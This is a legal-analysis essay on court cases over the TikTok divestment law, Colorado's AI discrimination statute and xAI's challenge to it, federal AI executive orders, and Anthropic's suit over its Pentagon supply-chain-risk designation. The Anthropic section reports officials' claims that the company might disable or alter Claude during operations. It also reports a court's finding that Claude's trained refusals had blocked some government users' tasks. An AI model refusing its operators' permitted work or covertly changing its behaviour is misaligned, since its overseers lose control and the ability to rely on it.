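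TikTok compared the Act to two historical punishments, confiscating property and barring a person from a profession. Ginsburg replied that a forced sale is not a confiscation, and that the Act is closer to a ban on engaging in a particular line of business, which courts do not regard as punishment. A law also isn't punishment in the historical sense if its target can always escape the burden by changing something, and TikTok could return whenever ByteDance sold it.

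The question about purpose was easy once the Act had passed strict scrutiny. A burden fails this test only if it is so disproportionate that nobody could believe the official reason, and Ginsburg thought removing a security risk was a conventional way to respond to it. He wrote that the legislators' intent "hardly merits discussion." A few isolated statements are not enough, and this part of the test cannot decide the case without "unmistakable evidence" that legislators wanted to punish. The exception in *O'Brien* therefore lets a judge consider hostile remarks but gives them very little weight.

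There was better evidence than the complaints about videos. In *The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, a page promoting the bill, the House Energy and Commerce Committee told TikTok to divest or "side with the Chinese Communist Party and face a ban." That comes close to accusing TikTok of disloyalty, the classic ground for a bill of attainder. But the statement also offers TikTok a choice, so the claim would probably have failed anyway.

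The Supreme Court did not review this part of the ruling. According to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, the Court had told the parties to concentrate on the First Amendment. The D.C. Circuit left open whether the ban on bills of attainder protects companies. The Second Circuit has held that it does. In 2002 it struck down a New York law that stopped the utility Consolidated Edison from charging its customers for the cost of an outage at a nuclear plant. That law declared that the company had been careless and made it pay for that. Congress, by contrast, found TikTok dangerous because of its owner and did not penalize the company for anything it had done.

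### AI laws that reach a few firms

The Supreme Court emphasized "the inherent narrowness" of its decision and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. China's role affected nearly every step of the analysis. It made the justices unsure whether the First Amendment applied, was part of the special characteristic that justified treating TikTok differently, and led them to defer to the government about a danger that had not yet materialized. In the appeals court, it was the only reason a law with a content-related justification could survive strict scrutiny. The attainder claim failed because TikTok could avoid the ban by shedding its Chinese owner, an option an American AI developer would not have.

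A state that named an American AI company in a statute would therefore lack most of what saved the TikTok law. Judges would be unlikely to give a state legislature the deference on national security that they gave Congress and two presidents. Describing the company without naming it would not necessarily help. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit struck down a federal provision that named nobody but in practice affected only Rupert Murdoch's company. The provision prevented regulators from extending the waivers that let the company own newspapers and television stations in the same cities. The judges found almost no connection between the provision and the purpose the government offered for it. A law that covers only the largest AI developers, measured by revenue or computing power, is easier to defend if the danger it addresses actually increases with a developer's size.

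The reasoning about mixed purposes does not depend on China, and it may be the most useful part of the decision for legislators. Suppose a state requires developers to test whether their models can assist cyberattacks, and one of the bill's supporters also complains that chatbots are too liberal. The state could argue that it would have passed the law for security alone, citing hearings and reports from before the vote. The argument would not help Florida or Texas, whose officials offered little besides the complaint about bias. It would also be weak if the law contained provisions that only the complaint could explain.

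Some Chinese AI products are the nearest parallel to TikTok. A chatbot whose operator stores Americans' conversations in China raises the same worry about data, although the president could not use the 2024 Act against it unless its users could see one another's content. A Chinese model that an American company downloads and runs on its own computers need not send any data to China, so the government would need a different reason to ban it. Hidden flaws in the code the model writes would be a security concern unrelated to anyone's opinions. Banning the model for slanted answers about Taiwan would rely on the justification that the Supreme Court declined to endorse and Gorsuch rejected.

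## Colorado's AI discrimination law: a purpose written into the statute

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, argued that Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination openly favored one side of a political dispute in its first definition. TikTok's lawyers, by contrast, had searched the law against their client for signs of a hidden purpose. xAI also quoted several Colorado officials, but they were criticizing the law, whereas officials in Florida and California had been promoting theirs. No judge ruled on the argument, because Colorado replaced the law five weeks after xAI sued.

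### What the law required

SB 24-205 regulated "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident. These decisions concerned education, jobs, loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The law called a company that built such a system a developer and a business that used one a deployer. If a hospital screened job applicants with software, the hospital would be the deployer and the software company the developer.

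Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination." Developers had to give deployers documentation of those risks and their tests for bias, publish a summary of how they managed the risks, and alert the attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had caused discrimination. Deployers had to adopt a risk management policy, assess each system's impact, tell people when AI was helping to decide something about them, and offer an appeal. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

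The law defined algorithmic discrimination as any use of AI that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" disfavoring people because of race, sex, age, disability, religion or another protected trait. Differential treatment means treating people differently because of the trait, while differential impact comes from practices that look neutral but disadvantage one group more than others, even if no one intended it. For example, a résumé screener that marks down gaps in employment may reject more mothers than fathers even though its designers never considered sex.

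The law's definition of algorithmic discrimination had an exception for companies that used a system solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." Nearly every duty in the law depended on this definition, so the exception affected nearly all of them.

### The governor's doubts

The legislature passed the bill on the last day of its 2024 session, less than a month after its introduction. The House vote was 41–22 and the Senate vote was 28–7, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill on 17 May and sent legislators a letter about what he disliked in it.

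Polis wrote that he appreciated the sponsors' interest in "preventing discrimination and prioritizing consumer protection" (The Colorado Sun, 2024). But he thought the bill created a "complex compliance regime" (Pluribus News, *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*), and he feared that a patchwork of state rules would hold back the industry. He also objected to the bill's definition of discrimination. Laws against discrimination generally forbid intentional acts, he wrote, but this one regulated results "regardless of intent." He asked legislators to reexamine this approach before the law took effect.

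Other officials came to share Polis's doubts. In June 2024 Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, jointly promised to revise the law. In August 2025 Weiser called it "really problematic." The legislature could agree only to postpone the law's start date, from February to 30 June 2026. Because only Weiser could enforce the law, he was the natural defendant when xAI sued, and the company could quote his criticism in its case.

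These quotations are poor evidence of purpose. The officials complained about cost, breadth and the prospect of 50 different state laws, and none suggested that Colorado wanted to impose its ideas about race on chatbots. xAI used the remark about intent mainly to argue that the law reached further than it needed to. Polis's description of civil rights law was incomplete, because the Supreme Court has allowed claims based on unintended impact in employment since 1971 and confirmed them for housing in 2015. But under strict scrutiny Colorado would have had to show that nothing narrower would work, which would have been hard after the governor and the attorney general had both asked for something narrower.

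### xAI's argument from the text

xAI, which had already sued over California's law on AI training data, filed its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) in the federal trial court in Denver on 9 April. It made six claims. They included vagueness and a complaint that Colorado was regulating business in other states, but the claims about free speech and equal protection depended on the definition and its exception.

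In its free speech claim, xAI argued that developers express themselves when they choose a model's training data and tune its answers. To avoid liability for unequal results, it said, it would have to retrain Grok or restrict what the model writes about people applying for jobs or loans. The law excused unequal results that came from widening an applicant pool to increase diversity, so xAI argued that developers had to apply the state's opinion about which inequalities are acceptable. xAI wrote that the law targeted only "what Colorado views as the wrong kind of disparate impact" and called this textbook viewpoint discrimination. It relied mainly on *R.A.V.*, the cross-burning case.

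The wording of the exception helped this argument. Exceptions usually describe an act, such as selling a used car privately, but this one also described a politically contested motive. Colorado's legislators had put no findings or statement of purpose in the law, so it contained little other evidence of what they valued.

In *Sorrell*, the Supreme Court used Vermont's own findings as evidence against its law. Colorado's law contained no findings, and xAI cited their absence in its challenge. Under equal protection, a state that classifies people by race to remedy past discrimination must identify that discrimination specifically and have strong evidence of it. xAI objected that the law contained no evidence at all and did not define "historical discrimination," and asked whether the phrase covered the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the nineteenth century. A page of findings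 about biased hiring or lending software would not have settled the constitutional question, but it would have given the state an answer to the charge that it had invented the problem.

xAI also had to show that a chatbot's answers express something. It pointed to differences among competing products, such as the images of popes and Vikings of various races that Google's Gemini once produced. Some of its evidence was weak. A blogger had asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive to a gas station 100 feet away to get gas for a car, and only Grok answered "drive." xAI saw "some form of eco-bias" in the others, though they had more likely misunderstood the question, and a reasoning error is not an editorial choice. The company's description of itself was awkward too. It called Grok free of ideological bias and called its own design choices "viewpoint-driven." The two can be consistent,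 since a publisher that cares only about accuracy still chooses what to publish, but a judge would have had to accept that a commitment to truth is a viewpoint.

### The Justice Department's two theories

On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, and the judge agreed the same day. It was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department raised only equal protection claims. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States join any equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public.

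Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, distinguish two theories in the Justice Department's complaint. The first is that the law compelled discrimination, because a company facing penalties for unequal results would adjust its system to even them out, and would have to consider race and sex to do so. The second is that the law authorized discrimination, because its exception let companies discriminate deliberately to promote diversity.

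The first theory describes a real tension. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, Connecticut, which had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates scored well enough. The Court held that an employer may do this only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a lawsuit over unequal impact. But the Court left the rule against unequal impact standing, and Colorado's version required only reasonable care.

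The second theory reads a lot into the exception, which mentioned only the pool of applicants. A company can widen that pool by recruiting at colleges it used to ignore, but not by ranking applicants by race. The exception also removed conduct from this law alone, so an employer who picked workers by race would still have violated federal law and Colorado's older Anti-Discrimination Act. xAI listed those statutes to show that Colorado already had narrower tools, which makes it harder to argue that the exception licensed anything. The government's best precedent is probably a 2001 ruling in which the D.C. Circuit struck down a federal rule that pressured broadcasters to aim their recruiting at women and minorities, but Colorado only permitted such recruiting.

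In the Justice Department's blunter press release (2026), Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said that states may not make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and accused Colorado of advancing "a radical, far left worldview." Her opinion of the law is not evidence of what Colorado's legislators intended.

### The defense Colorado did not have to file

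Weiser's answer to the complaint was due on 12 June, but the court suspended the deadline before then, and the state has not replied. Its obvious defense is that SB 24-205 was ordinary anti-discrimination law, which regulates what businesses do and affects speech only incidentally. The Supreme Court explained in 2006 that Congress may forbid employers to discriminate by race, and that although an employer must then take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only," this does not make the ban a regulation of speech. The majority in *R.A.V.* said something similar about workplace discrimination law.

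The statute's wording supports this defense. The definition covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, which suggests that the legislature was borrowing existing legal standards. It also protected everyone, so a white applicant marked down by a hiring tool because of race counted as a victim. In their June 2024 statement, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had described the same aim, writing that discrimination is illegal and that businesses should be held responsible for it.

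The defense gets weaker as the AI system gets further from the decision. Software that scores applicants and rejects the bottom half is making the employer's decision, so a rule about its scores regulates hiring. Grok might only summarize a résumé or suggest interview questions, but the law covered "any content" that someone used as a basis for a decision. For this point, xAI relied on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use its older anti-discrimination law to make a designer create websites for same-sex weddings.

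The law did limit the problem, though, because a developer's duty covered only risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses." xAI's consumer terms already forbid using Grok to make high-stakes automated decisions about others, but its terms for business customers don't. The duty would therefore have applied mostly where xAI sold Grok for work like screening applicants. A judge might have blocked the law for general chatbots and left it in force for scoring software.

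Colorado would have had to defend the reporting duties separately. xAI argued that Zauderer review could not apply, because a developer would have to describe its efforts in terms of the state's contested definition. The Ninth Circuit had used that reasoning against California's content moderation law, and in August 2026 Judge Cronan rejected a similar argument in New York. Neither ruling binds a court in Colorado.

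### The pause and the replacement

On 27 April 2026 Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a joint request to pause the case. His order, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces, bars the attorney general from enforcing SB 24-205, or any replacement passed in the same session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules. The judge gave practical reasons, such as saving litigation costs, and did not address whether the law was constitutional. Cooper and colleagues described the deal as protecting xAI, but the order's wording is not limited to any one company.

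Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It does not mention algorithmic discrimination, according to CFO Dive, so both the definition and the exception are gone. It also drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Businesses must instead tell people when automated technology materially influences an important decision about them, and give them more information if the decision goes against them. No company has to look for bias in advance. EPIC, a privacy group, said the bill removed "many important safety and testing requirements." Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time." Discrimination remains illegal under older laws, and Holland & Knight (2026) notes that a company can no longer use a contract to shift the cost of its own discriminatory use of the technology.

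It is hard to tell how much the lawsuit contributed. On 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued, a working group that Polis had convened published a proposal to drop the duty to prevent discrimination. But attempts to revise the law had failed for two years, and no legislator had introduced the proposal when xAI sued, so the suit probably added some urgency. Polis's letter would have carried little weight in court but seems to have mattered more in the legislature.

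The case is still open, and as of 16 November the court's docket showed no request for an injunction and no ruling on the merits. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on rules for the new law for 26 October 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but under Chung's order the attorney general cannot yet enforce it.

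If xAI continues its suit, it will have to amend its complaint, and the new law no longer contains the text that its viewpoint and race claims depended on. xAI could argue that the old purpose survives in the new law, which has the same sponsor and covers many of the same decisions. *Abbott v. Perez*, the Texas redistricting case, makes that argument difficult because xAI would have to prove that the legislature acted in bad faith when it passed the new law. A challenge to the disclosure duties is more promising.

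### The federal orders under the same test

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that criticizes SB 24-205 by name. The order accuses states of making companies "embed ideological bias within models" and claims that Colorado's law might force AI to produce false results. It also creates an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and tells the Commerce Department to list the burdensome ones by 11 March 2026. Cooper and colleagues observed in late April that the list had not appeared and that the Justice Department's announcement about Colorado did not mention the Task Force. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a new federal proposal in July still named the Colorado law, two months after its repeal.

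The December order has explicit political aims, but that probably does not make it vulnerable. An instruction to sue states restricts nobody's speech, and a judge decides such a suit by examining the state's law, regardless of why the government sued. The order would matter more if officials used it to withhold federal money. Weiser has said he would go to court if they did so over SB 24-205. He could then ask whether Congress had allowed the president to put that condition on the money, which a judge can decide without considering the president's views on diversity programs.

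Trump's earlier order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, raises the harder question about purpose. Issued in July 2025, it requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It describes DEI as a "pervasive and destructive" ideology and associates it with ideas including unconscious bias and systemic racism. Developers of these models may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

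If Congress imposed those terms on every chatbot sold in the United States, a challenger would not need speeches or posts to show the law's purpose. The text names a set of ideas and disfavors models that promote them, which is more explicit than anything in Colorado's exception. xAI's complaint quotes a warning from *Moody* about governments that change private speech to achieve their "own conception of speech nirvana," and that warning would fit such a law at least as well as it fits Colorado's.

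But the July order governs what the government buys. An agency has to choose some model, and it may care what the model tells its staff, just as a school board may care what is in the textbooks it orders. The Supreme Court has given the government more freedom when it spends than when it regulates. In 1991 it let federal officials forbid doctors in a government-funded family planning program to counsel patients about abortion. In 1998 it upheld a law telling the National Endowment for the Arts to consider "decency and respect" when awarding grants, although a law punishing indecent or disrespectful art would have been unconstitutional. A court would probably treat the order's neutrality rule as a product specification, and its hostility to DEI as a buyer's preference.

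That freedom has limits. In 2013 the Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because it governed what the groups said outside the program. A requirement that covers only the model an agency uses avoids that problem, but developers usually sell versions of one model to everybody. A company that can satisfy the government by writing separate instructions for its federal version need not change its public chatbot. If it has to retrain the underlying model, the government's preference will also affect what the public reads, though a judge might well regard that as the company's business decision.

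The Court also protected contractors in 1996, when it held that a Kansas county could not end a trash hauler's contract to punish him for criticizing its commissioners, unless its interests as a buyer of services outweighed his right to speak. Dhillon's remarks and the July order's account of DEI could be useful evidence in such a case. An agency that declines to buy a model because of how it answers questions has a strong defense. A developer would have a much better claim if the government cut off its contracts because of what its public chatbot said about affirmative action, or because its executives had criticized the president.

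## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic: two courts read the same posts

In March 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the language model Claude, sued the Trump administration for retaliation, as the Kansas trash hauler had sued his county's commissioners. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the company off in two social media posts that also attacked its politics. Nobody disputes who wrote the posts, so the case is a good test of what such posts can prove. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco held that the posts helped prove unlawful retaliation. Four weeks later a federal appeals court in Washington ruled, 2–1, that the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and found no causal connection between the exclusion and the company's advocacy.

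### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The military began using Claude in 2024. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes this history as undisputed. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, or alter the model or shut it down after delivery.

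In the fall of 2025 the department asked for a new contract allowing it to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department. He wrote that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address, and that Claude could not yet make lethal decisions reliably enough. He also offered more than once to help the department switch to another supplier.

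Both sides also argued in public. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, under a heading that dismissed "utopian idealism." That month Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February he discussed the subject with The New York Times. Reporters used unnamed sources to describe the negotiations, and they quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars."

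On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, and shut it out of government work. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what the national defense requires.

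Amodei answered on 26 February with a public statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. In it, he refused the contract term and criticized the Pentagon. Much of the litigation is about whether the government was punishing the refusal or the criticism.

### The posts and the paperwork

Trump posted on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, about an hour before Hegseth's deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and accused the "Leftwing nut jobs" there of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department into obeying their terms of service. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He wrote that the company would face "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition.

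Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour later. He accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned with the dangers of AI. He repeated the demand for "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. He also directed the department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Read literally, this barred a company that makes boots for the Army from using Claude for its payroll.

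Agencies obeyed Trump's post at once. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude the same day, and State Department staff were told, "per POTUS," to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP."

The official reasons came afterward. On 2 March, the next business day, Michael wrote a four-page memo on the danger Anthropic posed, although he was still negotiating with the company. Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. Michael wrote that the risk had grown from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an unacceptable threat. He gave four causes:

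- Anthropic insisted on terms that limited the department beyond what the law required.
- It asked for an approval role in operational decisions.
- It used the talks for its own public relations and began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press."
- Its leadership questioned the use of Claude during active military operations.

On the morning of 4 March, after the designation had been signed, Michael sent Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

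### One dispute under two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, which Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) describes. Section 3252 of the military's procurement code, which dates from 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, is worded more broadly and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology to disrupt its use, among other things.

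Congress gave the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit sole power to review exclusions under the 2018 law. It made no such rule for section 3252, so Anthropic could challenge that designation in an ordinary trial court. On 9 March the company petitioned the D.C. Circuit and filed a lawsuit in San Francisco. The lawsuit also challenged Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on dealings with military contractors.

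The department did not need either statute to stop buying Claude. *D.C. Circuit Review*, on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, points out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but chose a rarely used power instead. No defense secretary had ever applied the section 3252 label to an American company.

### Lin's finding of retaliation

On 26 March Lin blocked all three measures while the case went on. She wrote that punishing Anthropic for bringing public scrutiny to the government's position was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation." Five months later, on a fuller record, she entered final judgment for the company on that claim in a 59-page ruling that also covered the rest of the case.

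Lin applies Ninth Circuit law, which requires a company claiming retaliation to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in that response.

The government argued that Anthropic had only taken a commercial position on a contract, which was not protected speech. Lin relied on *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a public union's bargaining positions as speech on matters of great public concern. Amodei had been discussing how far the government should go in using AI for surveillance and war, and Lin did not think a pending contract made that subject a private matter. The government did not contest that its measures would discourage speech. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated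 that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

The dispute was about motive. Lin cited the officials' language about rhetoric, "virtue-signaling" and ideology, and the timing of their posts, which came the day after Amodei's statement. Hegseth also announced the designation publicly before anyone had begun the legal process for making one, which Lin thought made sense only as an attempt to make an example of Anthropic.

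Lin's reading of one phrase is open to question. In both posts, officials accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government, and Lin took this to mean pressure through the press. She reasoned that no other strong-arming had happened, since the private emails were polite and Anthropic had offered to leave quietly. But in the same sentence, Trump wrote that the company wanted to make the department obey its terms of service, which describes the contract dispute quite well. An official who thinks suppliers should not set conditions for the military may see a polite refusal as strong-arming.

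The memo is better evidence than either post. In it, Michael explained the decision to Hegseth, who would make it, and listed the company's behavior in the press among the things that had turned a manageable negotiation into a threat. He also complained that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the department. Hegseth alone made the determination, and he based it on this memo. Lawyers therefore don't have to show that a majority shared one person's reason, as they do when they quote a legislator.

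Lin overstated the point when she wrote that the memo rested "principally" on the company's public relations. Michael also blamed the contract terms and the supposed approval role, neither of which concerns the press. But Lin's conclusion does not depend on that word, because a motivating factor need not be the main one.

### The fear of sabotage

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the military had crossed its limits. If the department really believed this, the exclusion made sense whatever Amodei had told reporters.

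On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation, but the government could not support the claim. Anthropic filed sworn statements that it has no way to access a model once the military has it, that models don't change on their own after delivery, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government offered nothing to contradict these statements. Michael's second declaration, filed a week after the first, left out his earlier claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer the government was arguing that a future version of Claude might arrive with hidden flaws.

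That worry applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government was left with the claim that the department could not trust Anthropic in particular. Lin found that the company differed from its competitors only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

She also thought the government's conduct did not fit the fear:

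- Three days before the posts, Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude under the Defense Production Act.
- A day after the designation, Michael thought a new contract was close.
- In April, senior White House officials held talks with Amodei about working together on Mythos, the company's new model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

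The Defense Production Act threat is the least conclusive of these. A government can both depend on a supplier and distrust it, which is one reason supply chain laws exist. But forcing a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the military with software would be a strange way to prevent sabotage. Michael's 4 March email is harder to explain, because he had called Anthropic a "hostile party" two days earlier.

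### Would the government have done it anyway?

Once Lin found that speech was a motivating factor, the government faced the same burden as the school board that dropped Fred Doyle. It had to prove that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had kept quiet, not just that it could have.

The government's lawyers argued that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently. They pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without consequences, and that trouble began only when it rejected the contract term. They added that if the speech had bothered anyone, Michael would not have kept negotiating after Amodei's public statement.

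Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the negotiations. In her view, Michael was privately close to a deal while Trump and Hegseth were publicly punishing the company. She reasoned that if the department was willing to settle over the contract, the punishment must have been for something else. She also noted that the disputed limits had been in place for two years while the department praised Claude, and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument was in the newspapers.

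Another of her answers is weaker. The government had told her that it worried about secret changes to the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights." She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures by signing. But on 24 February Hegseth had threatened the designation only if the company refused. If the refusal made officials suspicious, their later distrust of Anthropic, even under contract, does not show how they would have treated it had it agreed.

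Lin also considered the more forgiving test from the trash hauler's case, which gives weight to the government's interests as a customer. She thought it did not fit, because a customer can end a contract but cannot order other companies to stop dealing with its former supplier. The government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the test does not cover measures of that kind. She wrote that Anthropic would have won even under that test, because a ban covering agencies with no role in national security went far beyond the risk the department described.

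Lin had to distinguish a recent case in which a similar argument had failed. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit considered hostile remarks in talking points that the administration had issued with an executive order. It ruled for the government because the order itself contained no such language and had a legitimate basis in national security. Lin reasoned that in Anthropic's case the hostile language was in the orders themselves. Trump and Hegseth had issued commands and insults in the same posts, so the government could not set the insults aside as commentary.

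### What else Anthropic won, and what it lost

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its other claims. The government violated the company's right to due process by blacklisting it without giving it a chance to respond. Under section 3252, the secretary must decide that no less intrusive measure would work and tell Congress which ones he considered, but Hegseth discussed none in his letters to Congress. The department's own rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael runs research and engineering. Lin also held that stubbornness over a contract does not make an American company an "adversary" under the statute.

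Lin also found signs of pretext, relying on the Supreme Court's ruling in the census case. Hegseth announced the outcome on a Friday, and the evidence for it dates from the following Monday and Tuesday. The government argued that an official may have a preference before an agency studies a question. Lin answered that the agency in the precedent the government cited had taken six weeks.

The government admitted that no law authorized Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity". Its lawyers then asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, because he had no power to order it. She declined because the order came from the head of the department, took effect immediately and remained in place. Military contractors' lawyers had taken it seriously enough to warn their clients.

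Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, having cited the relevant purchasing laws only in passing. Lin also ruled against Anthropic on one statutory claim involving five agencies, including NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, because they had not made a final decision to cut off the company. She ruled for several other agencies, including the Federal Reserve's board, that had not acted on Trump's order. She did not decide whether the government had also discriminated by viewpoint, because her finding of retaliation was enough. She also left the department free to stop using Claude and hire another supplier.

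### The D.C. Circuit's answer

In the Washington case, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. Their order already described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

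The judges asked both sides to address, among other things, whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivering them. At the argument on 19 May, Katsas and Rao seemed more concerned about Claude's unpredictability than about Anthropic's access to it. Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," and Rao called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson strongly criticized Hegseth's decision.

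On 25 September, Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk under the 2018 law. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left officials unsure that it would work when they needed it.

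The majority therefore did not need to believe that Anthropic was planning sabotage. The America First Policy Institute, a group allied with Trump, had made a similar point in the only outside brief supporting the government. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarizes the group's argument that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk "even without an intent to sabotage." The majority also rejected the due process claim, because the department had notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the decision.

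Eugene Volokh, the law professor who sued New York over its hateful conduct law, quoted the majority's First Amendment reasoning at length in Reason. Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. He wrote that Anthropic had promoted AI safety since its founding, and the department gave it a large contract anyway. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January, and Hegseth acted only when the company finally rejected the contract term.

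Katsas acknowledged the "pungent statements" in Hegseth's post but wrote that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether federal executive action is lawful. He still examined the post, and read it as a commercial complaint about the contract, with the insults incidental. Hegseth had written of "how not to do business" with the government, repeated his demand for access, and accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations.

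Henderson dissented. She concluded that the 2018 law did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not decide the First Amendment claim. (The Clearinghouse's summary incorrectly says she thought Anthropic fit the law's definition of a risk.) Katsas and Rao were the only judges on the panel to decide what the posts proved under the First Amendment, and both ruled for the government.

### Which speech, and who had to prove what

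The judges considered somewhat different speech. Katsas considered Anthropic's general advocacy, which he summed up in the opinion's introduction as "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology." The timeline weighs heavily against a claim based on that advocacy, since the company had been saying such things for years. Lin considered Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's contract demands in early 2026. That criticism was only weeks old when Hegseth made his threat, and the years of good relations before it are consistent with her theory.

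Even so, the ultimatum of 24 February is the best evidence for the majority's view. Two days before Amodei's statement, Hegseth named the penalty Anthropic would face if it refused his demand. The penalty followed the refusal, so the refusal is the natural explanation. Anthropic can answer that the threat came after weeks of unfriendly news coverage, but officials often threaten suppliers during hard negotiations for reasons unrelated to the press.

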